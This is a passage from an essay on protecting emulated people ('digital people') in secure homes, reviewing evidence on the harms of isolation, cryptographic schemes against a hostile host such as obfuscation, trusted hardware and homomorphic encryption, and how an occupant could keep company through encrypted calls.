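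Adults in a longer experiment did come to crave company. Tomova et al. (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, kept 40 healthy, sociable adults alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. They had no email or social media, and no fiction, because the researchers counted it as social stimulation. On another day they went ten hours without food. The participants were volunteers and knew exactly when the isolation would end, yet 36 of the 40 felt lonelier by the evening.

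After each session, the researchers scanned a part of the midbrain that responds when people want food or drugs. In the area most sensitive to reward, pictures of people socialising produced a stronger response after isolation than after fasting, and pictures of food showed the reverse. But the scans support the comparison with hunger only weakly, and the self-reports are the stronger result. Neither response was significantly stronger than on an ordinary day. The researchers also trained a program to tell pictures of food from pictures of flowers using hungry people's scans. On isolated people's scans, it could tell social pictures from flowers only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and it did about as well on scans from the ordinary day.

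Isolation also tires people. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* describes an experiment in which eight hours alone lowered people's energy about as much as eight hours without food. In its study during Covid lockdowns, people who lived alone and people who were more sociable had less energy on days they spent isolated.

Together these experiments are good evidence that involuntary solitude is unpleasant even in comfortable conditions. They can't show that it does lasting damage, because no ethics committee would let volunteers be isolated for long enough to test this.

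### Caves, polar stations and simulated spacecraft

Longer voluntary stays offer only limited evidence about the harm of isolation, because most of the people in them had company. *Timeless spaces* recounts how the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman and his student Bruce Richardson lived in Mammoth Cave in Kentucky for 32 days. They had each other, two meals a day from a nearby hotel, and letters. Kleitman was running the experiment, so he could presumably have ended it whenever he liked. In 2021 the Deep Time project sent 14 people into a French cave for 40 days without clocks. All had consented, and *Ultrasound assessments of organs and blood vessels* describes them fetching water and exploring together in a cold, wet cavern.

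Michel Siffre was truly alone in his cave experiments in the 1960s, though he too had chosen isolation and had a team supporting him. *Living without Light–Dark Cycle*, by Gabel, Delaunay and colleagues, reports that in those experiments the body clock ran on a cycle of about 24.5 hours without daylight. According to the review *Expedition Cognition*, researchers went underground mainly to study such rhythms, and loneliness was a side issue. *Human Physiology During Exposure to the Cave Environment* reports that during a two-month stay, people gradually took longer to count out what they thought was two minutes. Their reactions also slowed, but some of these findings come from a single person. The findings give some reason to expect that someone cut off from outside clocks will misjudge how long they have been alone.

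*Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 studies from quarantines, polar stations, submarines, laboratories, and real and simulated space missions. On a simulated voyage to Mars, six men spent 520 days with a strict routine and only one another for daily company. Antarctic crews of 13 or more stayed for about a year. They had signed up for the work and had limited contact with home, but could not leave in winter. In one of the few studies of people isolated alone, male students spent a week in a dome 2.7 metres across and were allowed to leave early.

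Across these different settings, stress tended to go with longer stays, confinement, and a lack of company and support. It also tended to go with expecting a longer stay, which suggests that how long people think they have left matters as well as how long they have already been there. Few of the studies were designed to examine isolation itself, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes. Polar and space crews are also unusual because they are chosen for the job and given a purpose. Spending a year in Antarctica with a dozen colleagues is more like living in a sealed home as a couple or small community than like Ana living in one alone.

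Space research also offers some evidence about bare surroundings. *Applications of methods of psychological support developed for astronauts* reports that virtual reality relieved "sensory hunger" in volunteers during dry immersion, which imitates weightlessness by floating people on water covered by a waterproof sheet. The experiment lasted three days, and the same set of relaxing videos would not have been enough for a long stay. A secure home needs variety as well as beauty, and its occupant may have to create that variety.

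### The boy in the sterile chamber

David Vetter was born in Texas in 1971 with almost no working immune system, and lived in sterile plastic chambers until shortly before he died in 1984, aged 12. His parents and doctors chose this for him, hoping a transplant would soon free him. When no suitable donor turned up, they could not let him out without exposing him to germs that might kill him. He had toys, lessons and television. His parents, sister, nurses and friends talked to him through the plastic, but could touch him only through thick gloves built into the wall.

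He was never in anything like solitary confinement, because the people who sealed him in to protect him also kept him company. His chamber is the nearest biological precedent for a home imposed on an emulated person who can still talk to people outside. One seriously ill child can't show what such a life does to people in general, but his case shows how a temporary refuge can become permanent when the people who build it have no reliable plan for ending it. A family that seals up an emulated relative to protect the relative's code could find itself in the same position if the threat never goes away.

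### What carries over to an emulated person

If a person's longing for company comes partly from how their midbrain works, an emulation that reproduces the midbrain should long for company too. It would be strange if Ana still remembered and loved her sister but never missed her. Someone might edit the need away, but the emulated person would then no longer be a faithful copy in that respect.

Harms that pass through the body are less certain to carry over to emulated people. Prisoners in Pennsylvania blamed their poor sleep on inactivity during the day and noise at night. An emulated person may be able to switch off the noise, but whether they can sleep properly depends on how the emulation handles sleep. The suicide findings carry over in a different form, because an occupant who can pause permanently could easily do so on their worst day, and in a cut-off home nobody would be there to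 talk them out of it.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for how to treat virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Roughly, we should assume that an emulated mouse might feel whatever a real mouse would feel in the same situation, and treat it accordingly. The principle extends naturally to people, and the case for it is stronger because an emulated person can tell us that they are lonely. If a year shut in at home without any human contact would be cruel to Ana in a body, we should presume that it is cruel to her as software.

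But the principle is a rule of caution, and it doesn't let us use a difference of 0.45 among American prisoners to forecast harm to emulated people. About half of the men in the Pennsylvania study had a diagnosis of mental illness, while the laboratory volunteers were healthy and socially well connected, and the first emulated people may resemble neither group. The principle also needs a comparable situation, and no biological person has spent forty years alone in perfect comfort or known that a thousand copies of them might be doing the same. A crude emulation might also suffer more or less than the original would, or in ways the original couldn't.

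### Which harms the home removes

Helplessness and uncertainty are the hardest features to judge, because no study here varied either one alone. Tomova cites earlier research in which people found solitude restful when they had chosen it, which suggests that control matters. But Elijah was miserable in the protective custody he had asked for, which suggests that choosing isolation as the lesser evil doesn't bring the same benefit. On uncertainty, the polar and laboratory studies suggest that the expected length of a stay is a source of stress. But *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* notes that disciplinary confinement seems no less harmful than other kinds of isolation, even though prisoners know its length in advance. That comparison is weak, because disciplinary confinement also differs from the other kinds in other ways.

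On balance, a secure home is best at removing the features of isolation that have the weakest evidence of harm. An occupant who is cut off should do better than a prisoner in some ways, since nobody starves or humiliates them, and worse in others, since their isolation is total. Designers should plan for real distress within the first subjective day and a serious risk of psychiatric symptoms within weeks. The table assumes that the occupant controls the interior.

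| Feature of a prison cell | Does a connected home remove it? | Does a cut-off home remove it? | Evidence that the feature itself does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of company | Yes, if contact is good enough | No; it also removes guards, letters and cellmates | Good for short-term distress; moderate for lasting harm, because prison studies mix it with other causes |
| Bareness, hunger and noise | Yes | Yes | Weak as a separate cause; Western and colleagues found almost no link once they allowed for contact and trust |
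| Idleness | Yes | Partly; there is plenty to do, but nobody to do it with | Moderate; many prisoners described it, and teenagers with games and hobbies still became bored |
| Humiliation by staff | Yes | Mostly; the host can't reach inside | Moderate; it comes mainly from interviews |
| Helplessness | Yes | Partly; the occupant controls the home but can't restore contact | Suggestive; no study here isolates it |
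| Not knowing when it will end | Yes; the occupant can end it | No | Mixed; expecting a longer stay goes with stress, but fixed terms in prison seem no less harmful |

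## Choosing protection against a hostile host

A secure home can spare its occupant the worst of a prison cell only if the host can't get in. Christiano describes how cryptography might keep the host out, where that protection stops and what resources it would need. An emulated person could instead own the computer, find a trustworthy host or rely on the courts. One of these more conventional options would probably serve most emulated people better.

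### How the controller works

In the scheme from *Secure homes for digital people*, someone writes the software for the home, obfuscates the home and the person together, and then destroys every unprotected copy of the person. Whoever does this has to be trustworthy, because they could keep an unprotected copy. The process also does not protect any copy that was stolen beforehand.

Standard obfuscation applies to circuits, which take an input, do a fixed amount of work and stop, but a person keeps going. Christiano's solution is an obfuscated controller that moves the person forward by one step each time the host runs it. Let Sₜ stand for the complete state of Ana and her home at step t, and C for the rules that produce the next state. Without any protection, the host would simply compute

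(Sₜ₊₁, outputₜ) = C(Sₜ, inputₜ)

where the input is whatever arrives from outside and the output is whatever Ana sends out. In the protected version, the host never sees Sₜ. It holds only an encrypted copy with a digital signature, a tag that nobody can produce without a secret key and that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The key is inside the controller, where obfuscation hides it. The host supplies the encrypted state and an input, and the controller then goes through these steps:

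1. It checks the signature on the saved state and refuses to continue if the signature is wrong.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies C, which advances Ana and her home by one step.
4. It encrypts the new state and signs it.
5. It returns the new encrypted state to the host, along with any message Ana has sent.

The host can't read Ana's thoughts, because they exist in readable form only inside the controller. It can't edit her, because any change invalidates the signature, and it can't get the controller to run a state it has invented. The host can influence her only through messages, and her home controls what happens to those.

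But the controller can't prevent the host from rewinding Ana, because it has no memory of its own. Its only record of her past is the encrypted file, which the host keeps. If the host saves Tuesday's file and supplies it again on Friday, the signature is still genuine, so the controller continues from Tuesday. Ana may have told the host something on Wednesday and no longer remember doing so. A more sophisticated program wouldn't help, because the host could also restore any record the program kept on an ordinary computer to an earlier value.

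Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers settled for this after a 2001 result ruled out an ideal form of obfuscation, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*, a summary of an essay by the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a later theorem by Goldwasser and Rothblum that this weaker kind is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. So if any efficient method can hide Ana's key, this one should. But that doesn't prove her key can stay hidden, and Christiano left the security analysis to his readers.

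Even with perfect cryptography, a host could attack the home's software or manipulate Ana herself. The software has to handle every message, and a host can send trillions of malicious ones in search of a bug that makes the home leak Ana's code. Christiano thought that with present-day software engineering this attack would succeed unless the home were extremely simple. A designer might therefore have one very small program check every incoming message before it reaches the more complex parts of the home, such as the garden. The host might also talk Ana into handing over her own code. She could guard against this by giving up the ability to inspect her code, though she would then have less control over her own mind.

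A host with enough of an emulated person's conversation might not need her code. It could train a model to imitate her, then practice on the model before approaching her. Encrypting her calls to friends would deny the host most of that material, but not what she says to the host directly.

### Keeping a single timeline

To prevent rewinding, the home needs something outside it that the host can't reset. Christiano's simplest candidate is a small piece of trusted hardware that resists tampering and keeps secrets even from its owner. The device has its own signing key and a counter, k. When it receives an input x, it signs the pair (x, k) and raises the counter by one. Ana's controller accepts an input only if the device has signed it together with the number of the step she has reached.

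Suppose Ana is at step 500 and the host sends her a friendly greeting. The device signs the greeting with the number 500 and moves on to 501. The host dislikes her answer, restores her to step 500 and tries a threat instead. But the device will now sign the threat only with 501, and a controller at step 500 rejects it. The host can still replay the original greeting, which has the right signature, but if the emulation is deterministic, Ana will give the same answer as before. The counter therefore stops the host from exploring different histories, though the host can still make her live through the same events again.

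The counter also makes Ana harder to rescue. A backup from last year can catch up only if someone feeds it every signed input she has received since then, in order. If the host loses one of those inputs, the backup can never get past that point. If somebody destroys the device, she can't accept any new input unless she arranged for a replacement. A designer who wants to protect her from both rewinding and accidents would have to store the signed inputs in several places, or let a group of trusted people authorise a fresh start.

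Forking requires a second device. Ana gives her controller the second device's public key so that it can recognise that device's signatures. From then on, the new copy follows the second device's counter. Ideally the manufacturer signs the public key of every device it makes, so that a host can't pass off an ordinary program as trusted hardware. Ana can start without enforcing a single timeline and add that protection once she finds hardware she trusts.

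A trusted person elsewhere could do the device's job, provided Ana was willing to wait for a message to go there and back whenever a new input arrived. Buterin would give the job to a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Unchained reports that he thinks copying is the one thing obfuscation can't prevent alone, and that blockchains are well placed to prevent it. Ana's controller could then refuse any input that didn't appear in the public record at the right step. The controller would need a reliable way to recognise the genuine record, because the host could show it an old or forged one.

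#### A hundred devices with two secrets each

Christiano also describes a scheme to use if general-purpose trusted hardware is too hard to build. It needs only a device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but not both. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number and stores two signed statements in it, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1.

At every step, Ana's controller has a list of 100 devices that it will use to check the next input. To move her forward, the host must supply that input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after. The controller puts all this through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if the file changes at all. Here the string is 100 bits long, with one bit for each device on the current list. The host must get the secret matching each bit out of the corresponding device,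 so if the first bit is 0, it needs the first device's secret for 0. The controller advances Ana only after checking all 100 signatures.

If the host restores Ana and tries another input, the controller's list still names the same 100 devices, but the new input gives a different string. At the first place where the strings differ, the host needs the second secret from a device that has already released its first. The device won't release both, so the second run stops there. Changing the list of new devices instead of the input doesn't help, because the list is hashed too.

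The host could get around this by finding two inputs that produce the same string. With 100 bits, an attacker who can add meaningless filler to both messages would expect to find a match after about 2⁵⁰ attempts, roughly a million billion, which large computers can manage today. Using 256 devices would raise the figure to about 2¹²⁸, too many for today's computers. The scheme also uses a lot of hardware. At 100 devices per input, a home that accepted one input every second would use up 8.64 million devices a day, and one that collected its mail hourly would use up 2,400 a day.

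#### The quantum sketch

Quantum computers might remove the need to trust a manufacturer. Unlike ordinary data, a quantum secret can't be copied. In Christiano's sketch, a small quantum computer holds such a secret, and the controller doesn't advance until the quantum computer has irreversibly changed the secret and proved that it did. To rewind Ana, a host would need the old secret, which would no longer exist.

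He gave the idea at least 85% odds of working but said it needed an expert's attention. It would fail against an attacker who could run the whole home on a quantum computer, and it doesn't protect copies stolen before the secret was set up. It also requires a quantum computer close to the home, because otherwise every input would be delayed. A related tool is the one-shot signature, in which the signer holds a quantum key that can sign only one message. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) uses indistinguishability obfuscation in its proofs, so progress on this tool doesn't avoid the overhead of obfuscation.

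### What the encryption costs

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscating everything would slow the work by a factor of about 10 billion. He doubted that research would ever make this fast enough, so he proposed obfuscating only the controller and protecting the rest with methods that slow it less. He guessed that the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also considered having the host prove that it had done the work correctly. He could imagine this slowdown being closer to a factor of 2 than to 100, but such proofs guarantee only that the answer is right, so the work must be kept private by other means. He hoped to reduce the computation needed for privacy by hiding only the state of the brain, and not the fact that the host was running one. A total slowdown by a factor of 2 would not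 have surprised him, although he thought 10 or 10,000 was also quite plausible.

The table shows how long Ana's friends would wait for her to live through one day at each slowdown, on a machine that would run her at ordinary human speed without encryption.

| Slowdown | Clock time for one subjective day | Where Christiano mentioned it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days | Hopeful outcome for the combined methods |
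| 100 | 100 days | Lower guess for homomorphic encryption |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | Upper guess for homomorphic encryption |
| 10,000 | 27 years | Pessimistic outcome for the combined methods |
| 10,000,000,000 | 27 million years | Full obfuscation |

A faster machine could make up for some of this. If a machine could run her unencrypted at 1,000 times human speed, a 1,000-fold slowdown from encryption would leave her at human speed, but at 1,000 times the cost. Without such a machine, she would struggle to hold a conversation with anyone outside.

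#### Obfuscation

Obfuscation began as a conjecture and now has a theoretical basis, but it is hardly used in practice. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with the main theoretical advance, a method that works for all programs of feasible size and rests on well-founded assumptions. The paper also describes an early line of constructions in which the size of the obfuscated program grew with the fifth power of the original's size, down from roughly the eleventh. At the fifth power, doubling a program's length makes its obfuscated version 32 times as large, which is a strong reason to keep the controller tiny.

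In *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still call obfuscation "far from practical". They replaced one notoriously slow stage with simple matrix products and estimate that this stage now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. It takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated total running time, but decryption takes up nearly all the rest and remains slow. In his June 2026 essay, Buterin put the run times of cautiously designed schemes at longer than the lifetime of the universe. Christiano's ten-billion-fold slowdown, at which one second of computing would take 317 years, looks optimistic by comparison as a description of what anyone could do now.

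Buterin hopes that researchers and AI tools will reduce obfuscation's overhead by many orders of magnitude. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, scheduled the group's first obfuscation of a program with 64 or more input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Sixty-four bits are enough for only eight letters of text. The goal is still important, because a program with 64 input bits has too many possible inputs for anyone to list every answer, as they could with very few bits. But Ana's state would probably run to trillions of bits, and even a controller that checked only a short proof about her state would need a much larger input than 64 bits.

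#### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to being usable. Kun (2026) says in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the inputs, the outputs and everything in between stay hidden from the computer running the program unless someone breaks the cryptography. HEIR, the Google tool Kun works on, converts ordinary programs into programs that run on encrypted data. It can handle four example AI models that Kun calls small but nontrivial, though these are far smaller than a brain emulation.

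Each operation on the encrypted data adds a little random error, according to *DARPA Launches DPRIVE*, a Homeland Security Today article on a US military programme to build faster hardware. If the error grows too large, nobody can recover the data. The computer therefore has to reduce the error from time to time through a process called bootstrapping, which takes an enormous amount of computing. On current processors and graphics cards, encrypted work can take a thousand or even ten thousand times as long as ordinary work, according to Root.cz's *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty*. That is somewhat worse than Christiano's guess for the eventual slowdown.

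In February 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip built only for this kind of mathematics. According to Intel's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, the chip performs seven basic operations at 1,074 to 5,547 times the speed of a 24-core server processor. Root.cz reports that in a demonstration it cut the time to check a voter's ballot against an encrypted database from 15 milliseconds to 14 microseconds.

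Intel's five-thousand-fold speed-up compares Heracles with an ordinary processor doing the same encrypted work, not with unencrypted computing. An unencrypted emulation could also run faster on specialised chips, so dividing a ten-thousand-fold slowdown by five thousand would understate the slowdown that remains. Heracles also has only 48 gigabytes of fast memory, far less than the terabytes Christiano allowed for the home's furnishings. The chip makes a slowdown in the hundreds more plausible, but nobody has measured the slowdown for anything like an emulated brain.

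Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption requires somebody to hold the key. If Ana's whole mind runs under it, her outgoing messages are encrypted too, and someone must decrypt them before the host can deliver anything readable. Whoever can do that can probably decrypt her mind as well. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* describes how many blockchain systems divide the key among a committee so that no single member can decrypt anything alone. Ana could appoint a committee of friends, but the host would have to let her reach them, and the arrangement would fail if too many of them conspired or died. The obfuscated controller would make the committee unnecessary, which is why Christiano's design still needs some obfuscation.

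### Trusted hardware today

Trusted hardware is already on the market and runs programs at much closer to normal speed. Kruger and Georg (2026), in *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens*, built a system that keeps data sealed inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Before opening the data, the protected area checks that the program asking for access exactly matches one the data's owners have approved. It can also prove to outsiders which software it is running. An emulated person could use the same arrangement to allow only their own home to open their file.

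The system is a small proof of concept that runs basic programs on ordinary processors and doesn't support graphics chips. Kruger and Georg haven't yet measured its speed, and they acknowledge that the known weaknesses of the Intel hardware apply to it. Commercial trusted hardware in general has this problem, and researchers have broken it repeatedly. Manufacturers repair the flaws they learn about, but a hostile host has the device in its own building, can attack it for as long as it likes, and has no reason to install the repairs.

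How much a hardware break would hurt Ana depends on what the hardware does. If it runs her whole mind, a host who breaks in can read, edit and copy her at will. If it only keeps the counter for an obfuscated home, the host can rewind her but still can't read or edit her mind. Running the whole person on trusted hardware is therefore a reasonable stopgap while encrypted computing is slow, as long as nobody assumes it is equally secure. It protects better against a careless or curious host than against a determined one.

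### How long the cipher has to last

Encryption protects a stolen file only until somebody breaks the cipher. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports. Most secrets, such as credit card numbers, lose their value with age, but a copy of Ana from 2026 would still be a person in 2060 who could suffer or be put to work. Re-encrypting her with a better cipher protects only the copies that she or her friends control. A thief who decrypted an old copy could also ignore the counter, because he could reach her mind without going through the controller that checks it.

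The cipher therefore has to last for as long as anyone might want to run her. Suppose, for illustration, that a cipher has a 1% chance of failing in any year. Its chance of failing within a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Encrypting the file twice, with unrelated ciphers, so that a thief would have to break both, reduces this to 40% if the failures are independent. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 9.5% for one cipher and 0.9% for two.

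Such failures are a practical concern. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aim to withstand quantum computers, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

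The announcement is good evidence that a cipher can look sound for a long time without being so, but it doesn't show that anyone has broken homomorphic encryption or obfuscation, which mostly rely on the different mathematics of lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the encryption is secure because certain questions about the grid are very hard to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic said their discovery was unrelated to lattice papers that Anthropic had published at the end of November.

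Those papers matter more for secure homes, even though they describe no practical attack. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to independent researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless lost some long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have an extra pattern that makes encryption faster. It called the result "a limited signal" that further weaknesses could turn up, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The other papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices.

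The fast forms of homomorphic encryption use structured lattices. Buterin says in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* that the result affects the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS but not GSW, which is very inefficient. Heracles supports BFV and CKKS. A cautious designer may therefore have to choose between a home that runs at a tolerable speed and one that is more likely to stay secure for a century. Diamond iO has a different weakness, since its security depends partly on an assumption that its own designers introduced.

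The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems whose ciphers can be replaced quickly. This is sound advice for a stored copy of Ana, which friends can encrypt twice with almost no extra computation, but it's much harder to follow for a running one. Running one homomorphic scheme inside another would roughly multiply their slowdowns, so two schemes that each slow a computation by a factor of 1,000 would together slow it by a factor of a million. There are also few schemes with different foundations to combine. Buterin said that researchers "desperately need" other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

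### Owning the computer, trusting a host or relying on law

If Ana instead runs unencrypted on a computer she owns, she loses no speed, and nobody is in a position to block her messages at the machine itself. But she would need somewhere to keep the computer, and a robot body or a reliable friend to guard it, repair it and pay for its electricity. A burglar who got past that guard would find her mind unprotected, so she should at least encrypt her stored backups and keep the keys somewhere else.

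Most people would probably rent space from a host, as they now rent space for their photographs. A good host can offer full speed, backups in several cities and neighbours who run at the same pace. But it has as much power over its tenants as a hostile host would, and it may go bankrupt, change owners or hire a dishonest technician. Trusted hardware is most useful here, because it protects tenants from the technician without slowing them down much. Dividing the keys among several hosts in different countries would also help, since one bad owner could not open a stored file alone.

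Law can make a host act, which no cipher can do. A court could order a company to keep Ana running, deliver her mail or hand her over to another host, and could fine it if it refused. The prepaid contract imagined in Cold Takes depends on such enforcement. Law works best against hosts that have an address, assets and a reputation to lose, and even then courts usually act only after somebody has noticed the harm.

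These options fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. For everyday life, a host that Ana has good reason to trust, under a legal system that recognises her, gives her more than a sealed home would and costs far less. Encrypted backups protect her from thieves while she is in storage. The obfuscated home is for a stolen copy that has nobody to trust and is beyond the help of any court. If it could be built affordably, much of its value would be as a deterrent, because a thief has little to gain from stealing a person they can't read, edit or rewind.

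A thief with nothing to gain from Ana has no reason to torment her, but also no reason to pay for her electricity. Cryptography can make the host's computation useless unless the host follows the rules, but it can't make the host run Ana or deliver messages. She can change that only by becoming her own host or by having some power over the one she has.

In the table, secrecy means that the host can't read the occupant's mind or home, and integrity means that it can't alter them.

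| Option | Secrecy | Integrity | No rewinding | Continued running | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated home alone | Yes, while the cipher and the home's software hold | Yes, on the same condition | No | Host decides | Host decides |
| Obfuscated home with a counter, two-secret devices or a quantum secret | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, while the outside equipment holds; exact replays remain possible | Host decides; losing the equipment can also end it | Host decides |
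| Homomorphic encryption with an outside keyholder | Yes, except from the keyholder | Only with proofs that the host computed correctly | No | Host decides | Host decides, and the keyholder must help |
| Whole person inside trusted hardware | Until someone breaks the hardware | Until someone breaks the hardware | Only with a counter the host can't reset | Host decides | Host decides |
| Occupant's own computer | Until someone breaks in | Until someone breaks in | Until someone breaks in or steals a copy | Occupant decides, as her own host, while power and repairs last | Occupant decides at her end; network operators can still cut the line |
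| Trusted host | Host's promise | Host's promise | Host's promise | Host decides, and has promised to continue | Host decides, and has promised to connect her |
| Law | Penalties for hosts a court can reach | Penalties for hosts a court can reach | Penalties for hosts a court can reach | Host decides, under threat of penalties | Host decides, under threat of penalties |

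## Providing company inside a secure home

Even if the host delivers Ana's messages, she still needs people to talk to, a way to check who they are, and a running speed they can keep up with. She could call friends in their own homes, bring guests into hers, share a sealed home with a whole community, fork herself, or talk to artificial companions.

### Calls between two homes

In the call Christiano described, each occupant decides how the other appears. Ana may see herself and her friend Ben at her kitchen table while Ben sees a beach, as long as their homes match on anything they both want to point at or pick up. The call takes little extra computing because both minds are already running.

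The host carries the messages between the two homes, so Ana has to assume that it will read, alter or forge whatever it can. The usual defence is to give each person a pair of keys. Ben's private key never leaves his home, while anyone may have his public key. He signs files with the private key, and the public key lets other people check his signature without being able to produce one. A call could begin like this:

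1. Ana's home sends Ben's a random number that it has never used before.
2. Ben's home signs that number, both their names and its half of a temporary key, and returns them with a random number of its own. A recording of an earlier call would fail here, because Ben signed a different number then.
3. Ana's home checks the signature, then signs Ben's number and its own half of the temporary key.
4. Both homes combine the halves, encrypt the whole conversation with the result, and delete the temporary key when the call ends.

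In the classic method of combining the halves, both homes start with the same large prime number p and another number g. Ana's home picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. Ben's home picks b and does the same with gᵇ. Each home then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and again takes the remainder, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ. The host has seen both halves but can't feasibly work out the combination. A large quantum computer could, so Ana and Ben should use one of the newer post-quantum methods, which serve the same purpose but use different mathematics.

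None of this helps if Ana has the wrong public key for Ben. A host that gave her its own key and claimed it was Ben's could relay their conversation while listening in. She should therefore store her friends' public keys before the home is sealed, along with the keys of a few people who can vouch for new acquaintances.

Rewinding can expose what is said on a call too. If the host restores Ana to the moment before she answers, and this time holds back one of Ben's messages, her home may encrypt two different answers with the same random numbers. The host can then learn part of both answers by comparing the encrypted versions. Careful software can reduce this risk, and keeping her home to a single timeline removes it.

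#### When someone steals a friend's key

A thief who gets Ben's private key can pose as him in every new call to Ana, even if her home works perfectly. Christiano accepted this limit in the discussion under his post. Old calls stay secret if both homes deleted their temporary keys. If Ben lives unencrypted on a rented server, his host can take the key from his files or listen at his end, so a call is only as private as the less protected of the two homes.

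A stolen copy of Ben would be harder to detect than an impostor. A question about an old holiday might expose an impostor, but the copy remembers the holiday, has the key and believes he is Ben. He may also be speaking under threat. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated people, the economist Hanson (2016) expects them to want reliable records of their copy history. With such a record, Ana could at least check how many copies of Ben should exist.

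Once Ben discovers the theft, he can announce that his old key is no longer valid, but the host may not deliver the announcement. Ana's home can guard against this by accepting Ben's key only with a recent confirmation from people she trusts, so that the key expires if the confirmations stop. Ana has to know the date to tell whether a confirmation is recent.

### Checking the date against a public record

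A reader of Christiano's post suggested that emulated people should refuse to run unless they can read from and write to a popular blockchain. Each block in this public record has a timestamp and a link to the previous one. Under proof of work, computers compete to solve a hard puzzle for each new block, so extending the record takes a lot of computing.

Ana posts a random phrase to a blockchain, waits for it to appear, then watches more blocks follow it. An old recording of the blockchain can't contain her phrase, so a host that wants to deceive her has to make the new blocks itself. On Bitcoin, a block appears about every ten minutes, so a thousand blocks take roughly a week. A host with 1% of the network's computing power would need nearly two years to forge that many.

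This is expensive, but the host can pause Ana while it works, and she won't notice the wait. A host in 2090 could also cut off the record at 2060 and extend it by solving puzzles that were hard for computers in 2060 but are easy for its own. Ana would then believe it was still 2060. The reader suspected that a different system, proof of stake, might prevent this. In that system, people who add blocks put down deposits that they can lose for cheating. It would probably help, but people who have already withdrawn their deposits could still sell their old keys to a forger.

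The record would also show Ana how fast she is running. If she posts twice, thirty subjective days apart, and the timestamps are 300 days apart, she is running at a tenth of human speed. The record could carry news articles too. Some might be false, but the host couldn't give Ana and Ben different histories of the world without forging a separate record for one of them. The reader's proposal also let Ana limit her own copies. She would regularly post a short fingerprint of her current state and stop if she found too many entries in her name. This would catch copies who had diverged from her, but she couldn't count exact copies living through identical events, because they would post identical entries.

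### Speed and distance

Ana may not want to know the date if it shows her how quickly her friends are ageing. At a 10,000-fold slowdown, an hour's talk with someone at normal speed takes 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. Full obfuscation slows her ten-billion-fold, so one subjective second takes about 317 years and her friend would die before she finished saying hello. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) discusses emulations at roughly this speed because Hanson wanted to know how slow the cheapest ones would be. Grace comments that immortality at these rates "looks a lot like dying". An emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

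Emulated people slowed by the same factor can talk to each other normally. If Ana and Ben both run 10,000 times slower than normal, an hour's talk feels like an hour to each of them, even though 417 days pass outside. A circle of friends could all run under encryption at the same speed and stay in touch with each other, though they would lose touch with everybody else. If Ana is slowed by a factor of 1,000 and Ben by 100, he lives through ten minutes for each of hers. He would have to slow to her speed for a call, or they could write letters.

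Speeding up causes the opposite problem, because no signal travels faster than light. At 1,000 times human speed, a delay of 0.1 seconds feels like 100 seconds. Let τ be the longest subjective delay that two friends will tolerate before an answer can reach them, s their speed relative to a biological person, and c the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message and its answer travel the distance d twice, which takes 2d/c of clock time and feels like 2ds/c. The greatest distance at which they can talk comfortably is therefore

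d = cτ / 2s

Friends running at 1,000 times human speed have to live within about 30 kilometres of each other if they can tolerate a delay of 0.2 subjective seconds. Hanson gives 15 kilometres for the same speed, which fits a tolerance of 0.1 subjective seconds. The practical limit would be shorter because light is about a third slower in glass fibre and the equipment adds delays.

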